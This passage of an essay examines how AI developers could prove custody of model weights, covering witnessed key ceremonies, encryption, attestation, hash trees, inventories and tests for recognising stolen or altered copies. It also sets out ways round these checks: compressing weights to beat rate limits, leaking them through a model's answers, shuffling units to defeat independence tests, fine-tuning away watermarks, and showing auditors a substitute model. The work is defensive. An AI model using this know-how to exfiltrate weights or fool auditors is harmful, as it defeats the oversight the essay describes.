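seconds. That is 4.7 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 19 days at 10 megabits per second.

A root key can leave through almost any connection in a fraction of a second, so slowing its network down wouldn't help a CA protect it. Model weights are much larger, so a developer can slow the copying enough that somebody may notice it. In May 2025, alongside its statement about Claude and biological weapons, Anthropic said its protections included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, though it called these limits preliminary.

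The first measure is the same dual control that CAs apply to backups, while the second has no equivalent at a CA. Both can leave records that an auditor could read later. She would need to know when to start reading and which file the records are about, which a ceremony would establish.

A thief could get past a rate limit in less than 19 days by shrinking the file first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the time at 10 megabits per second to about five days. A network limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building. RAND recommends, among other controls, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit and using hardware-based encryption, which would make a stolen disk useless without the key.

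### Which checkpoint counts

Training has no obvious end. Developers typically train a model on a huge amount of text, train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then keep adjusting it after release. The developer therefore has to begin the ceremony by naming one checkpoint, a decision that a CA never faces, and the witness has to record the checkpoint's hash and the time.

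Choosing an early checkpoint is better for custody, because fewer copies exist at the end of the first, expensive stage of training than at release, when testers and product teams have had the model for weeks. Somebody who stole that checkpoint could also finish the training at a small part of the total cost, so a ceremony that covered only the released version would leave out a copy nearly as valuable. However, the developer then has to connect every later version to the one the witness saw.

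The witness also needs reason to believe she is looking at the right model. A developer could bring a weaker model to the ceremony and keep its best one elsewhere. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* describes the same trick in ordinary audits, where a provider gets one model certified and deploys another, and users can't tell. A CA can't gain much this way, because browsers will accept only signatures from the key in the witness report. For weights, the witness could run difficult tests on the checkpoint and compare the scores with the developer's claims about its best model. This would catch a crude substitution, but not a developer who had trained two good models and mentioned only one.

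Several research groups are working on the more ambitious approach of checking the whole training run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to a ceremony in name. It describes a system built to let researchers prove which data they trained a model on. The "witness" is a signed record that software writes during training. For each update, the record stores a hash of the data used and fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so nobody can swap in different weights between updates.

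To make a fingerprint quickly, the software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table with fewer columns and hashes the smaller result. A trainer who changes only a few weights will almost certainly alter the result. The software also repeats a random sample of the updates to check that they give the recorded outcome. If it repeats each update with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ false ones all escape repetition is

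$$(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is one per cent, 300 false updates would all get past this check about one time in twenty. A single false update would usually get past it, so the system also depends on the fingerprints.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their 2-billion-parameter reference run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. Mistral Large 4 is about 500 times that size, and nobody knows whether the overhead would stay that low. The practical version also relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate or alter it. They chose this approach because it is faster than a cryptographic method with stronger guarantees. The assumption may be reasonable for a leaderboard of academic models, but a state that doubts another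 state's developer would be very unlikely to accept it.

An older scheme, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), has an auditor repeat the training. Both sides save hashes of the weights as they go. If the final results differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through, then from halfway through the half that contains the disagreement, and so on. In a run of a million steps, 20 comparisons find the exact step where the results diverged. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so two honest parties could disagree. The scheme controls for this and reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. But repeating a frontier run would cost about as much as the original.

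Two other designs put an observer's equipment inside the data centre. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* proposes an auditor-side device on the network between the machines, which observes the run from the moment the developer sets the initial weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, separates collecting the evidence from examining it. Network taps record the traffic, the system immediately commits to those records, and checkers later examine a random sample in rooms with no outside connection. These devices would come much closer to filling the role of an auditor who is in the room before the key exists.

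They are also much more than a ceremony needs. All four projects aim to show what happened in training, but even a perfect record of training would not rule out a second copy of the final checkpoint on somebody's disk. To support a claim about custody, the witness needs to identify the file and find its copies, and she can do a fair amount of both without knowing how the developer trained the model.

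### Copies that exist before anyone arrives

Suppose a run lasts 90 days and the training software saves a checkpoint every six hours. At 2.1 terabytes each, the 360 checkpoints would fill 756 terabytes. Real checkpoints are bigger because they also include the data needed to resume training. The developer will have deleted many of them to save space and copied some to other machines for testing. It may have backed up a few at a second site or with a cloud company.

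The ceremony therefore needs an inventory. The training software's log gives the time of each save. Storage systems list the files they hold, and access logs show which machines read them. The witness can compare these lists and ask about any checkpoint that appears in one but not in another, much as Schellman did with Starfield's records. She can then watch staff delete whatever the developer doesn't need.

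Deletion is hard to witness, though, and a "deleted" message on a screen is weak evidence of it. Storage systems often just remove a deleted file from the index and leave the data in place until something else overwrites it. Large systems also keep spare copies on other disks in case one fails.

Encryption offers a better method if the developer plans for it before training begins. The software encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key when saving it, and an HSM holds the keys. To delete a checkpoint, staff erase its key in front of the witness, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. Staff therefore erase a few thousand bytes in a known device instead of hundreds of terabytes of checkpoints. The method fails if somebody has kept a decrypted copy.

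There are ways to prove that the machines' own memory has been erased. At a meeting that two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held in May, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined how such proofs could help establish what is going on in a data centre, according to the account in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory receives 80 gigabytes of random data, and then has to return a hash of all of it combined with a fresh number. Random data can't be compressed, so if the chip had kept 10 gigabytes of weights, it would be missing 10 gigabytes of the data and could not compute the hash. The checker also has to disconnect the chip or demand a very fast reply, so that it can't fetch the missing data from another machine. The proof shows only that one chip doesn't hold the weights at one moment, and can't show whether it sent them elsewhere the day before.

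A developer may also have promised to keep some weights, as Anthropic did in November 2025 when it committed to preserving the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. A custody auditor looks for undisclosed copies, but *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about the opposite problem, that a developer could quietly delete an old model without anyone ever knowing. The post estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. At that cost, a developer could just as easily keep a copy that isn't on any list.

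So the deletion has to be selective. The developer keeps a stated number of encrypted copies at stated places, as a CA keeps backups of its root key, and deletes the rest. The witness can then report how many copies she saw kept and how many she saw destroyed. She can't see a copy that someone made during training and left out of every log, or one that a hacker took. She can count only the copies the owner presents, as was the case with the keys that CAs destroyed in 2020. The witness at a root ceremony knows that no copies of the key existed beforehand, but here she has to rely on the developer for the starting number.

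### A small key for a large file

A CA can keep its root key in an HSM permanently because the HSM does the signing. No comparable device could run a large model. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of 2.1 terabytes of weights would need at least 27 of them, not counting the memory the model uses while running. A developer with many users runs many such groups of chips, and each group has to read the complete weights.

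Because the weights can't stay in the HSM, the ceremony protects a key to them instead. The HSM generates a 256-bit wrapping key, which a machine uses to encrypt the chosen checkpoint. Staff store only the encrypted file, which anyone may then copy without learning anything useful. The wrapping key is smaller than a root key, so the ceremony can protect it with the methods CAs already use for small secrets, including scripts, smart cards, backup HSMs and Shamir's method.

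HSMs are too slow to encrypt terabytes in a reasonable time, so the wrapping key has to leave the HSM for another machine, which holds both the key and the readable weights for an hour or so. The script should require staff to keep that machine off the network and wipe it afterwards. Later, each group of chips that runs the model needs the key too. Unlike a root key's HSM, which gives out only signatures, this one has to give out the key itself, so the important question is who receives it.

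Remote attestation is meant to answer it. A chip with this feature can sign a statement about the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The HSM, or a server in front of it, follows roughly this procedure:

1. The machine that wants to run the model asks for the wrapping key.
2. The server replies with a random number that it uses only once.
3. The machine's hardware signs a statement containing that number, a hash of the software it has loaded, and a public key that the machine has just made.
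4. The server checks the signature, and checks that the software's hash is on its approved list.
5. It encrypts the wrapping key with the machine's new public key and sends it.

The random number in the second step stops anyone from reusing an old statement. The public key in the third step stops a go-between who passes along someone else's valid statement, because only the machine that made the statement can read the reply.

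People could approve the list and any change to it, but not every server start, since a big service starts servers all day. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), which is about the custody of digital assets, mentions HSMs that hold a master key and act only when enough approvers have signed. A developer could set its HSM to accept a new list only with, say, three signatures out of five. If one of the required signatures had to come from an outsider, the developer couldn't add a program that exports the weights without her agreement, which would give her a power similar to that of ICANN's crypto officers.

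An older design could bring the witness in before training starts. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes how several parties who don't trust each other with their code or data can train a model together on chips from Graphcore, a British manufacturer. Each party supplies a random number, and a security component combines the numbers to compute the keys that encrypt the checkpoints and the final model. As long as one party is honest, the others can't predict the keys, and the component releases them only if all parties agree. The design was meant for people who pool training data, but a witness could be one of the parties. If she contributed her random number at the start, no checkpoint would be written to disk in readable form, which would solve most of the inventory problem. But the developer would presumably dislike being unable to open its own model without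 her agreement.

### What the hardware can do so far

All this depends on confidential computing, in which chips keep the weights hidden from the people who run the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that it is now possible to get proof that nobody has tampered with the code on an AI chip, that the expected model has been loaded, and that both are running in an encrypted environment. It also lists serious limits. One rules this out for now, because current versions of confidential computing are generally not suitable for training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A 2.1-terabyte model falls into this range.

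The protection is also weak against someone who has tools and physical access to the hardware. Confidential computing is mostly sold to customers who rent a cloud company's machines and don't want the company to see their data. In a ceremony for weights, the developer may own the building that houses the hardware, and the outsider wants to know, among other things, whether the developer has kept extra copies. The developer could work on its own chips undisturbed for months. Tamper-evident enclosures could help, and *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests using them to prevent or at least record such attacks, but an inspector would have to return to check the seals.

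Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's keys. A chain of certificates links the chip's signature to a root key held by the manufacturer, and anyone with a copy of that key could forge attestations from chips that don't exist. A careful witness at a developer's ceremony would therefore want to know how the manufacturer created its root key and whether anyone witnessed it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar judgement about checking how rival states use AI chips. They set out six largely independent ways to check that countries follow rules on using thousands of chips for several months. Features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they have unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and countries might have to replace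 chips that are not secure enough. One open problem is verifying where a model is located in a system when its owner is trying to hide it, which is very close to the problem of custody. Baker and colleagues think network taps and power meters would be easier to add to existing machines, and that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner because they need no new technology.

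A ceremony held today could therefore put the wrapping key under good control in an HSM, but for a very large model, the HSM would have to release that key to ordinary servers. The developer's administrators could then probably read the weights out of memory. The encryption would still be useful because it would protect stored copies, including backups and lost disks, from anyone who can reach the storage but not the servers.

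### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard, already covers much of this procedure. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a developer preview of it in September 2026 for AI companies whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

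The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the hashes of the approved software and the kind of hardware evidence required. The model's builder and a custodian who runs the service that releases the key both sign it. The release follows the five steps above. The machine must also renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop running the model and wipe its key.

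Siddique describes a small trial on his own computer in which a request with the approved software hash got the key and one with a different hash did not. The trial used made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key, without any weights or protected hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the 91 public tests also rely on synthetic certificates and leave out the cryptographic checks for GPUs, which would hold most of the weights. OPAQUE says it has run the real exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but no one else has vouched for that so far. One H100 can hold about a twenty-seventh of Mistral Large 4.

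OPAQUE and Siddique acknowledge the weak points. Attestation confirms that the approved software is running, even if that software can export the weights. Somebody therefore has to read the software before its hash goes on the list, and a witness who signs the list without doing so has approved a hash without checking what the software does. Help Net Security adds that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Siddique also acknowledges that the reference program can mark a key as wiped without proving that the key is gone from the machine's memory.

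For a ceremony, the most interesting part of the format is its two signatures, one from the builder and one from the custodian. When a developer runs its model in its own data centre, the same company would normally fill both roles, and the second signature would add nothing. If an outside body acted as custodian, the format could record its consent without changes.

### Naming the file

A root key doesn't work if it is altered. In the toy RSA example, changing the private key $d$ from 7 to 8 would make the signature 31 instead of 16. The check would give 25 instead of 4, so every browser would reject the signature. But if somebody changes every weight in a model by a tiny amount, the model will answer most questions as before. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that further training,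 merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards while it performs its tasks as well as ever. Testing doesn't help identify such a copy, since "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

The ceremony should therefore identify the file by its hash. A single SHA-256 hash would be enough. Hashing 2.1 terabytes at one gigabyte per second would take a tolerable 35 minutes, but checking any part of the file later would require hashing the whole file again.

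A hash tree avoids this. The witness's software cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and goes on until one hash is left. With four blocks $B_1$ to $B_4$ and hash function $H$:

$$h_i = H(B_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

The sign $\|$ means that one hash follows the other. The last value, $R$, changes if any bit in any block changes. To check the third block against $R$, an inspector needs only that block, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. Our example has 2,100 one-gigabyte blocks, and to check one she would need the block and at most 12 hashes of 32 bytes each. She could visit a data centre a year later, pick 60 blocks at random and check them in about an hour. If five per cent of the blocks were different, she would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least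 one.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a tree with one hash for each layer of the model. This single-author draft, written for the body that sets internet standards, lapsed on 2 October 2026. It is one of the few documents on AI models to mention key ceremonies, but only to protect the developer's root key, which signs the keys that sign the hashes.

A more widely supported format is the Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that it contains a list of all the model's files, each with its hash, and one signature over the whole list. The list can include settings and other files the model needs, so nobody can swap one of them undetected, even if the weights stay the same. Large developers usually split the weights over many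 files, and an inspector can use the list to check one file without hashing the rest, much as with a hash tree.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, after training, optimising and packaging it. Signing then is early enough for its purpose, letting customers confirm that they have downloaded what NVIDIA uploaded, but far too late to establish custody of the weights.

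A signature is also only as informative as the statement it covers. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that a model's producer sign explicit claims about it, so that users can decide whether to trust whoever made them. A witness could use the same method. The developer would sign the list of files, and the witness would sign a separate claim, for example that on a given day she saw staff encrypt the listed files with a key from a particular HSM.

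*Safety cases we can check together*, another forum post, suggests that the developer publish a hash of every model version in use and deposit an identical copy with a third party, to be revealed later. Unlike a root certificate's hash, this hash would let anyone offered a stolen copy check that it was genuine. The developer can avoid this by publishing $H(s \,\|\, R)$ instead, where $s$ is a long random number that it keeps secret. It can't change $R$ afterwards, and it can show $s$ and $R$ to an inspector in private. Depositing a copy puts the weights in one more place, which is odd for a measure meant to support custody. If the developer deposits a copy at all, it should be the encrypted file without the key.

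### Versions that the hash doesn't recognise

A hash can't show that two files are nearly the same. Suppose three weights are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07, and a developer rounds them to the nearest tenth to save memory. They become 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The model will probably behave much as it did before, but every block of the file has changed, so every hash in the tree has changed too. Further training has the same effect. An inspector who finds the rounded file on a server can't tell from the hashes whether it comes from the model at the ceremony.

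Developers make such versions all the time, so the ceremony's record would be out of date within weeks unless somebody extends it. Sharif's draft has a useful format for extending it. When a developer makes a lower-precision copy, it signs a record with the hashes of the original and the copy, the conversion program, and the largest and average error in each layer. An auditor with access to both files can repeat the conversion or measure the errors herself. For a version that has had more training, the record could give the parent's hash and the training job that changed it. The auditor would find this harder to check, because repeating the training takes more computation than repeating a rounding step.

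CAs don't need a witness when they create their own intermediates, but the intermediates still appear in the annual audit. A developer could likewise hold a full ceremony once for each major training run and log the versions that come from it, with an auditor reviewing the log every year. The comparison is imperfect because an intermediate's key can't be used to recover the root key, whereas a later version of a model contains almost everything of value in the original. Each version therefore needs its own encryption and inventory entry, even without a witness.

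None of this requires a thief to record a stolen copy. If the thief trains the copy even briefly, its hash won't match any on record.

### The order of events

A workable script could look like this, if the developer starts preparing before training does:

1. Before the run, the developer and the witness agree on which storage systems may hold checkpoints. An HSM creates the keys that will encrypt them.
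2. During the run, the software logs the hash, time and location of every checkpoint it saves.
3. At the end, the developer names one checkpoint and stops all copying. The witness computes its hash tree with her own software, and runs her tests on the model.
4. The HSM generates the wrapping key under multi-person control, and staff back it up to a stated number of other HSMs.
5. A machine with no network connection encrypts the checkpoint. A second one decrypts the result, and the witness checks that the hash tree comes out the same.
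6. She goes through the inventory with staff, who then erase the keys of the earlier checkpoints and any readable copies of the chosen one.
7. The approvers sign the first list of software that may receive the wrapping key.
8. She signs her report. It includes the protected hash of the weights, the number and location of the copies, the serial numbers of the HSMs, and a hash of the script itself.

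The fifth step has to come before the sixth. If the encryption has gone wrong and staff have already deleted the readable copies, the developer loses weights that took months to train, and no developer will accept a ceremony that carries this risk. The wrapping key also needs good backups, because losing it would make the weights unrecoverable. A CA that loses a root key can generate a new one in seconds, although introducing it takes a few difficult years.

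Hashing, encrypting and test-decrypting 2.1 terabytes at one gigabyte per second would take about two hours, so steps three to five could fit into a day or two, depending on the tests. The inventory will take much longer. For a run with hundreds of checkpoints on several storage systems, the witness would probably need weeks to go through the logs before the ceremony, and the developer would have to give her access to systems that outsiders normally never see.

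## Which later claims about who holds the weights would the record support?

Suppose a developer held this kind of ceremony for a 2.1-terabyte model, and two years later a government asks it who has the weights. The developer produces the witness's report. It might use the report to back up any of five claims:

- This file is the one that the witness recorded that day.
- The controls described in the report were in place that day.
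- Nobody had another complete copy that day.
- No copy has left the developer's control since.
- A model that has turned up elsewhere is a copy of this one.

The report would be very strong evidence about the file and fairly good evidence about the controls. It would be much weaker evidence about whether other copies exist, which is what governments care about most.

### The file and its date

To check the file, an inspector recomputes its protected hash, using the random number the developer kept secret, and compares the result with the value in the report. A match leaves practically no doubt that the file's contents are the same as those hashed for the report.

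The date is easier to doubt because it depends on the witness's signature. A developer and a dishonest witness could sign a report in 2029 and date it 2027, much as WoSign backdated its certificates. An honest witness can rule this out by publishing a hash of her signed report the same day, for example in a public log like those browsers require for certificates. A report backdated to 2027 would have no matching entry from that year.

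Even then, a match shows only that the file existed by that day. It doesn't show who trained the model, or whether the developer's customers are now getting answers from this file. The last of these may be the easiest to establish. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. One method is to rerun some requests on a separate machine and compare the answers. Anthropic has promised a prototype of a system that would tie a model's answers to a particular set of weights. An inspector could use such a system to check whether today's service runs on the file from the ceremony.

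### The controls that day

The witness can test the controls as well as look at them. If the HSM is supposed to need three cards, she can ask two card holders to try without the third. She can have a machine with unapproved software request the wrapping key. If the developer says it limits a connection to 10 megabits per second, she can send a one-gigabyte file over it, which should take more than 13 minutes. Deloitte couldn't evaluate controls that Entrust hadn't used, but a ceremony gives people a reason to use controls that might otherwise sit idle.

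The witness can test only the routes she knows about. If the developer claims that nobody can change the list of approved software without three signatures, it is also claiming that no administrator has another way in, and her tests can't rule that out. The claim also covers only the day of the tests, so the report would still be true if staff removed the limit on the connection the next morning.

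### Showing that something doesn't exist

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe an "asymmetric burden of proof" in checking agreements between states. A state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks the capability, it may have to provide a lot of evidence of different kinds, and the other side may still have doubts. Even if an inspector visits every site that the state has declared, there may be others she doesn't know about.

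Baker and colleagues divide the inspection of AI chips in the same way. Inspectors have to check that declared uses follow the rules, and separately that there are no large undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. An inspector checking custody of weights likewise has to examine the copies on the developer's list, and then look for copies that aren't on it.

Unlike a government hiding a missile, a developer may also not know that another copy of its weights exists. If a hacker copied them without its knowledge, the developer may sincerely tell the witness that there are no others.

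According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors deal with negative claims in three ways, and a ceremony could use each to some extent. One is to start from a declaration, which gives inspectors something definite to check. Here the developer might declare three encrypted copies in three named places, and the witness can check the hash of each.

Inspectors also look for things missing from the declarations. Besides comparing the storage and access records, the witness could ask to see purchase records for large disks and interview staff separately about any test copies they remember making.

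The remaining method relies on inputs whose supply is known and limited. If a state has a million AI chips and inspectors know what 950,000 of them are doing, any secret project has to fit on the other 50,000 (or on chips that the state made secretly). The method works well for training, which uses many chips, but badly for copies of the model. Even if the witness could account for 99.9 per cent of a developer's 100 petabytes of storage, which would be a remarkable achievement, the remaining 100 terabytes could hold 47 copies.

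The developer's claim should also cover late checkpoints and converted versions of the model, although this makes the claim harder to check. A checkpoint saved six hours before the chosen one is a different file but is worth nearly as much to a thief, and so is a four-bit version, which takes up only 525 gigabytes. A claim about exact copies alone could be true even if someone else had a nearly identical model.

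A more thorough search would expose more of the developer's systems to the witness. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal information about his security forces that other countries could use against him. A developer might similarly worry that the weights could leak through a team with access to all its storage.

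Checking can still be useful despite these limits. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, telling Congress in 1988 that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He was defending a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned a class of missiles, and he thought its checks were good enough. But I think incomplete verification is a bigger problem for weights than for missiles. A few hidden missiles would have mattered much less than a few hundred, whereas someone with one hidden copy of a model can make as many more as they like.

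### How confidence falls over time

Showing that no copy has left since the ceremony requires evidence for every day since then, such as records of who received the wrapping key, who changed the software list and how much data left the network. Later audits have to supply those records, starting from the ceremony's list of copies.

Some ways of leaking weights are also hard to monitor. A hacked server could leak them gradually through its answers to users. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) conclude that checking the answers can limit this leakage but not eliminate it.

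A simple calculation shows how the doubts add up. Let $c$ be an outsider's confidence that no unrecorded copy existed on the day of the ceremony, and $q$ the chance that one appears in any later quarter. If the quarters are independent, her confidence that there is still no such copy after $n$ quarters is

$$P_n = c(1-q)^n$$

The figures here are invented, because nobody has measured either quantity for an AI developer. With $c$ at 90 per cent and $q$ at 1 per cent, her confidence after eight quarters is $0.9 \times 0.99^8$, or about 83 per cent.

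| Confidence on the day (invented) | Chance of a new copy per quarter (invented) | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 74% |
| 95% | 1% | 88% | 78% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 86% | 81% |
| 50% | 1% | 46% | 41% |

For about the first two and a half years, a better ceremony that raises the first figure from 90 to 95 per cent helps more than halving the quarterly risk, but after that halving the risk helps more. A developer that expects people to rely on the record for five years should therefore probably spend more on everyday security than on the ceremony.

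The last row might describe a rival state. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that attestations from hardware in a data centre controlled by an adversary are probably not enough on their own to defend against a state. A government that distrusts the developer, the witness or the hardware starts from a lower figure, which careful record-keeping afterwards can't raise.

The quarters aren't independent, either. A hacker who is inside the network in March is more likely than usual to be there in June, and a company that had good security one year probably has it the next. The outsider also can't use the formula to tell which of these companies she is dealing with.

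### What a search is worth

Confidence doesn't have to keep falling. Suppose that after eight quarters an independent team searches for unrecorded copies and finds none. If the search had a chance $d$ of finding such a copy, and never raises a false alarm, confidence goes from $P$ to

$$\frac{P}{P + (1-P)(1-d)}$$

If confidence starts at 83 per cent, a search that finds nothing raises it to 87 per cent when the search had a 30 per cent chance of finding an existing copy, and to 98 per cent when that chance was 90 per cent. If the chance was 10 per cent, the search adds little more than one percentage point. An expensive search that would probably have missed the copy is therefore weak evidence, however many people took part.

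Two searches help more if they would miss different things. If each has a 30 per cent chance of success and they are independent, they raise confidence to 91 per cent. If both teams read the same access logs and the thief deleted his entry, the second search adds nothing. So it is better to combine a search of the logs with a source that doesn't depend on them, such as staff interviews or a separate record of network traffic.

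Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without getting caught. Both are less suitable for verifying custody than for the large projects Baker and colleagues have in mind, because a secret training run on thousands of chips needs a large staff, any of whom might talk, whereas one administrator can copy a file without involving anyone else.

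Still, a ceremony would make it easier for an employee who has seen an unlisted copy of the weights to decide whether to report it. If her employer had told a witness there were three copies, she could report that there was a fourth, which is simpler than reporting a general worry about security.

### A thief who stays quiet

People discover many thefts when the thief uses what he took. Someone who uses a stolen root key against Chrome's users has to put his certificate in a public log, but someone who runs a stolen model in private doesn't have to publish anything. A state could use a stolen model to look for flaws in other countries' software or to help train its own models, without outsiders seeing any of the output.

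He wouldn't need much hardware. Stored at four bits per weight, the 2.1-terabyte model fits in the memory of seven H100 chips, not counting the working memory it needs to run. Checks like those Baker and colleagues describe, which are meant for projects with thousands of chips, would be unlikely to detect seven. Harack and colleagues also conclude that a state can't reliably learn in detail what another state is computing unless the other state cooperates.

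If a developer says two years later that nobody has found a stolen copy, that is only slight evidence that none exists. It rules out a thief who published the weights and makes a thief who openly sells access less likely.

### Recognising an altered copy

If a copy turns up, its hash will identify it only if nobody has changed it, and a thief has good reasons to change it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the main ways to do this: training the model further, storing it with fewer bits, cutting parts out, and merging it with another model. An investigator has to recognise a changed copy from its weights, if she can get them, or from its answers.

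The best results come from examining the weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ask whether two models were trained from the same random starting numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, and the order in which the file lists them doesn't affect the model's answers, provided that the connections match. The random start largely determines which unit does which job. Two models with separate starts would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a stolen copy keeps the original's units in place even after more training.

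The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how well the two orders agree. For $h$ units, where $d_i$ is the difference in position for unit $i$, the agreement is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Suppose each model has five units, and units 1 to 5 of the first model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the second. Two units are out of place by one position each, so $r = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Of the 120 possible orders, five agree at least this well, so agreement this strong would happen by chance one time in 24. With thousands of units, strong agreement by chance is so unlikely that an investigator can ignore that possibility.

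Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model's developers had started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), and the test still detected the relationship. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

An investigator can choose this test's false-alarm rate in advance, under assumptions about how the developer trained the first model, and doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the second. But a thief can defeat the test by shuffling the units after he has finished training, so a negative result doesn't clear him. Zhu and colleagues built another test for such cases, which lines the units up again before comparing them. It gave values near zero, which indicate that the models are related, for every related pair they tried, even when they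 had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also gave the expected results on 141 unrelated pairs. However, they only observed this second test's error rate and did not prove it.

Both tests treat a model as independent if its developer trained it from scratch on another model's answers. This is the right result for custody, because anyone with access to the answers can train such a model without having the other model's weights.

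### Marks that show up in the answers

A thief who sells access to a stolen model won't hand over its weights, so an investigator can only ask the model questions. It helps if the developer has planted a mark beforehand, typically by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it probably came from the same weights.

Some of these marks survive much better than others. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that moderate further training completely erased one mark, Chain&Hash. It also reports that its own proposed mark stayed close to 100 per cent recognisable after the researchers merged the marked model with one specialised in mathematics. *DNF* (2026) reports that recognition of a mark it calls HashChain fell to zero after further training, while another, IF, stayed at 100 per cent.

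*KinGuard*, however, says that a version of IF is unreliable after further training and that merging quickly erased it, whereas *DNF*, which came out the same month, found that IF survived merging well. Differences in the models or settings could explain the disagreement, but if an investigator had to rely on IF in a dispute, the other side's expert would have a paper to cite against it.

*ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it forget selected facts. The paper reports that the model gradually recovers those facts with further training, so the mark fades. All three papers tested much smaller models than the one in our example, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, and *KinGuard* used at most 52,000 training examples to try to remove a mark. A state with a stolen frontier model could do far more.

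### False matches

Wrong accusations are a serious problem because there are so many models to check. Suppose an investigator screens 1,000 models, one of which is a stolen copy, with a test that always recognises a copy but also flags 5 per cent of innocent models. She gets about 51 matches, and 50 of them are wrong. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a collection of 149 models to evaluate methods that rely only on a model's answers. Because of the false-alarm problem, it separately scores their performance at false-alarm rates of 5 per cent or lower. Even 5 per cent is too high for an accusation between governments without other evidence.

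An accuser can also cheat. *SELF* (2025) shows that the results of some methods depend on inputs that the examiner chooses. Choosing them carefully raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 per cent without changing either model.

An honest accuser can make a similar mistake. On 1 January 2026 the head of a South Korean AI company claimed that Solar Open 100B, which its rival Upstage had built for a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch, came from a Chinese model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found 96.8 per cent similarity between the two models in one type of layer.

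The accuser had used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. The numbers in these layers start near 1 and stay near it, so the lists point in almost the same direction whatever the models learn. For example, the lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of $4/4.04$, or 99 per cent. But if you first subtract the average of 1 from every number, as the Pearson correlation does, the similarity is zero. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), Upstage pointed out that unrelated models also scored about 99 per cent on the accuser's measure. Cho Kyunghyun, a professor at New York University, said that the Pearson correlation made more sense here, and it came out near zero for the two models.

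Digital Today reported that Upstage also showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with roughly 2,000 more watching online. Upstage said the disputed layers made up about 0.0004 per cent of the model. The accuser apologised the next day for going public before checking further.

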